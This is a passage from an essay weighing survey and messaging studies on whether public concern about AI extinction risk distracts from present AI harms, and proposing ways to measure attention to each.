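The experiments are good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to share out. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the distraction claim as simply false. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Someone answering a survey can rate every risk as serious, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on extinction cannot spend the same morning on welfare algorithms. The study did not measure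 how politicians, editors or research funders divide their time and money, or what effect months of headlines would have.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say that extinction talk has not mobilised many people, which is another reason to doubt that it crowds out everything else. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report that concern about AI rises when the messages describe nearer harms, such as losing work or damage to relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations and wanted to know which messages to use, since spending a campaign's budget on messages about extinction leaves less for messages about jobs.

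The charge of distraction also depends partly on what AI can do. Farrell and colleagues could call superintelligent agents a distraction because they thought language models were not developing in that direction. Models that prove famous conjectures and work for hours without help make it harder to dismiss the question of extinction by saying that the technology is only a kind of library catalogue, though they do not show that extinction is likely. Critics also cannot dismiss the question by pointing out that companies benefit from sounding powerful, since a company can have a commercial motive for saying something true.

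Researchers could test the version of the claim that the survey experiments leave open. They could count committee hearings, research grants and news stories about each kind of harm before and after a wave of extinction warnings, such as the one in spring 2023, to see whether attention to present harms rose or fell.
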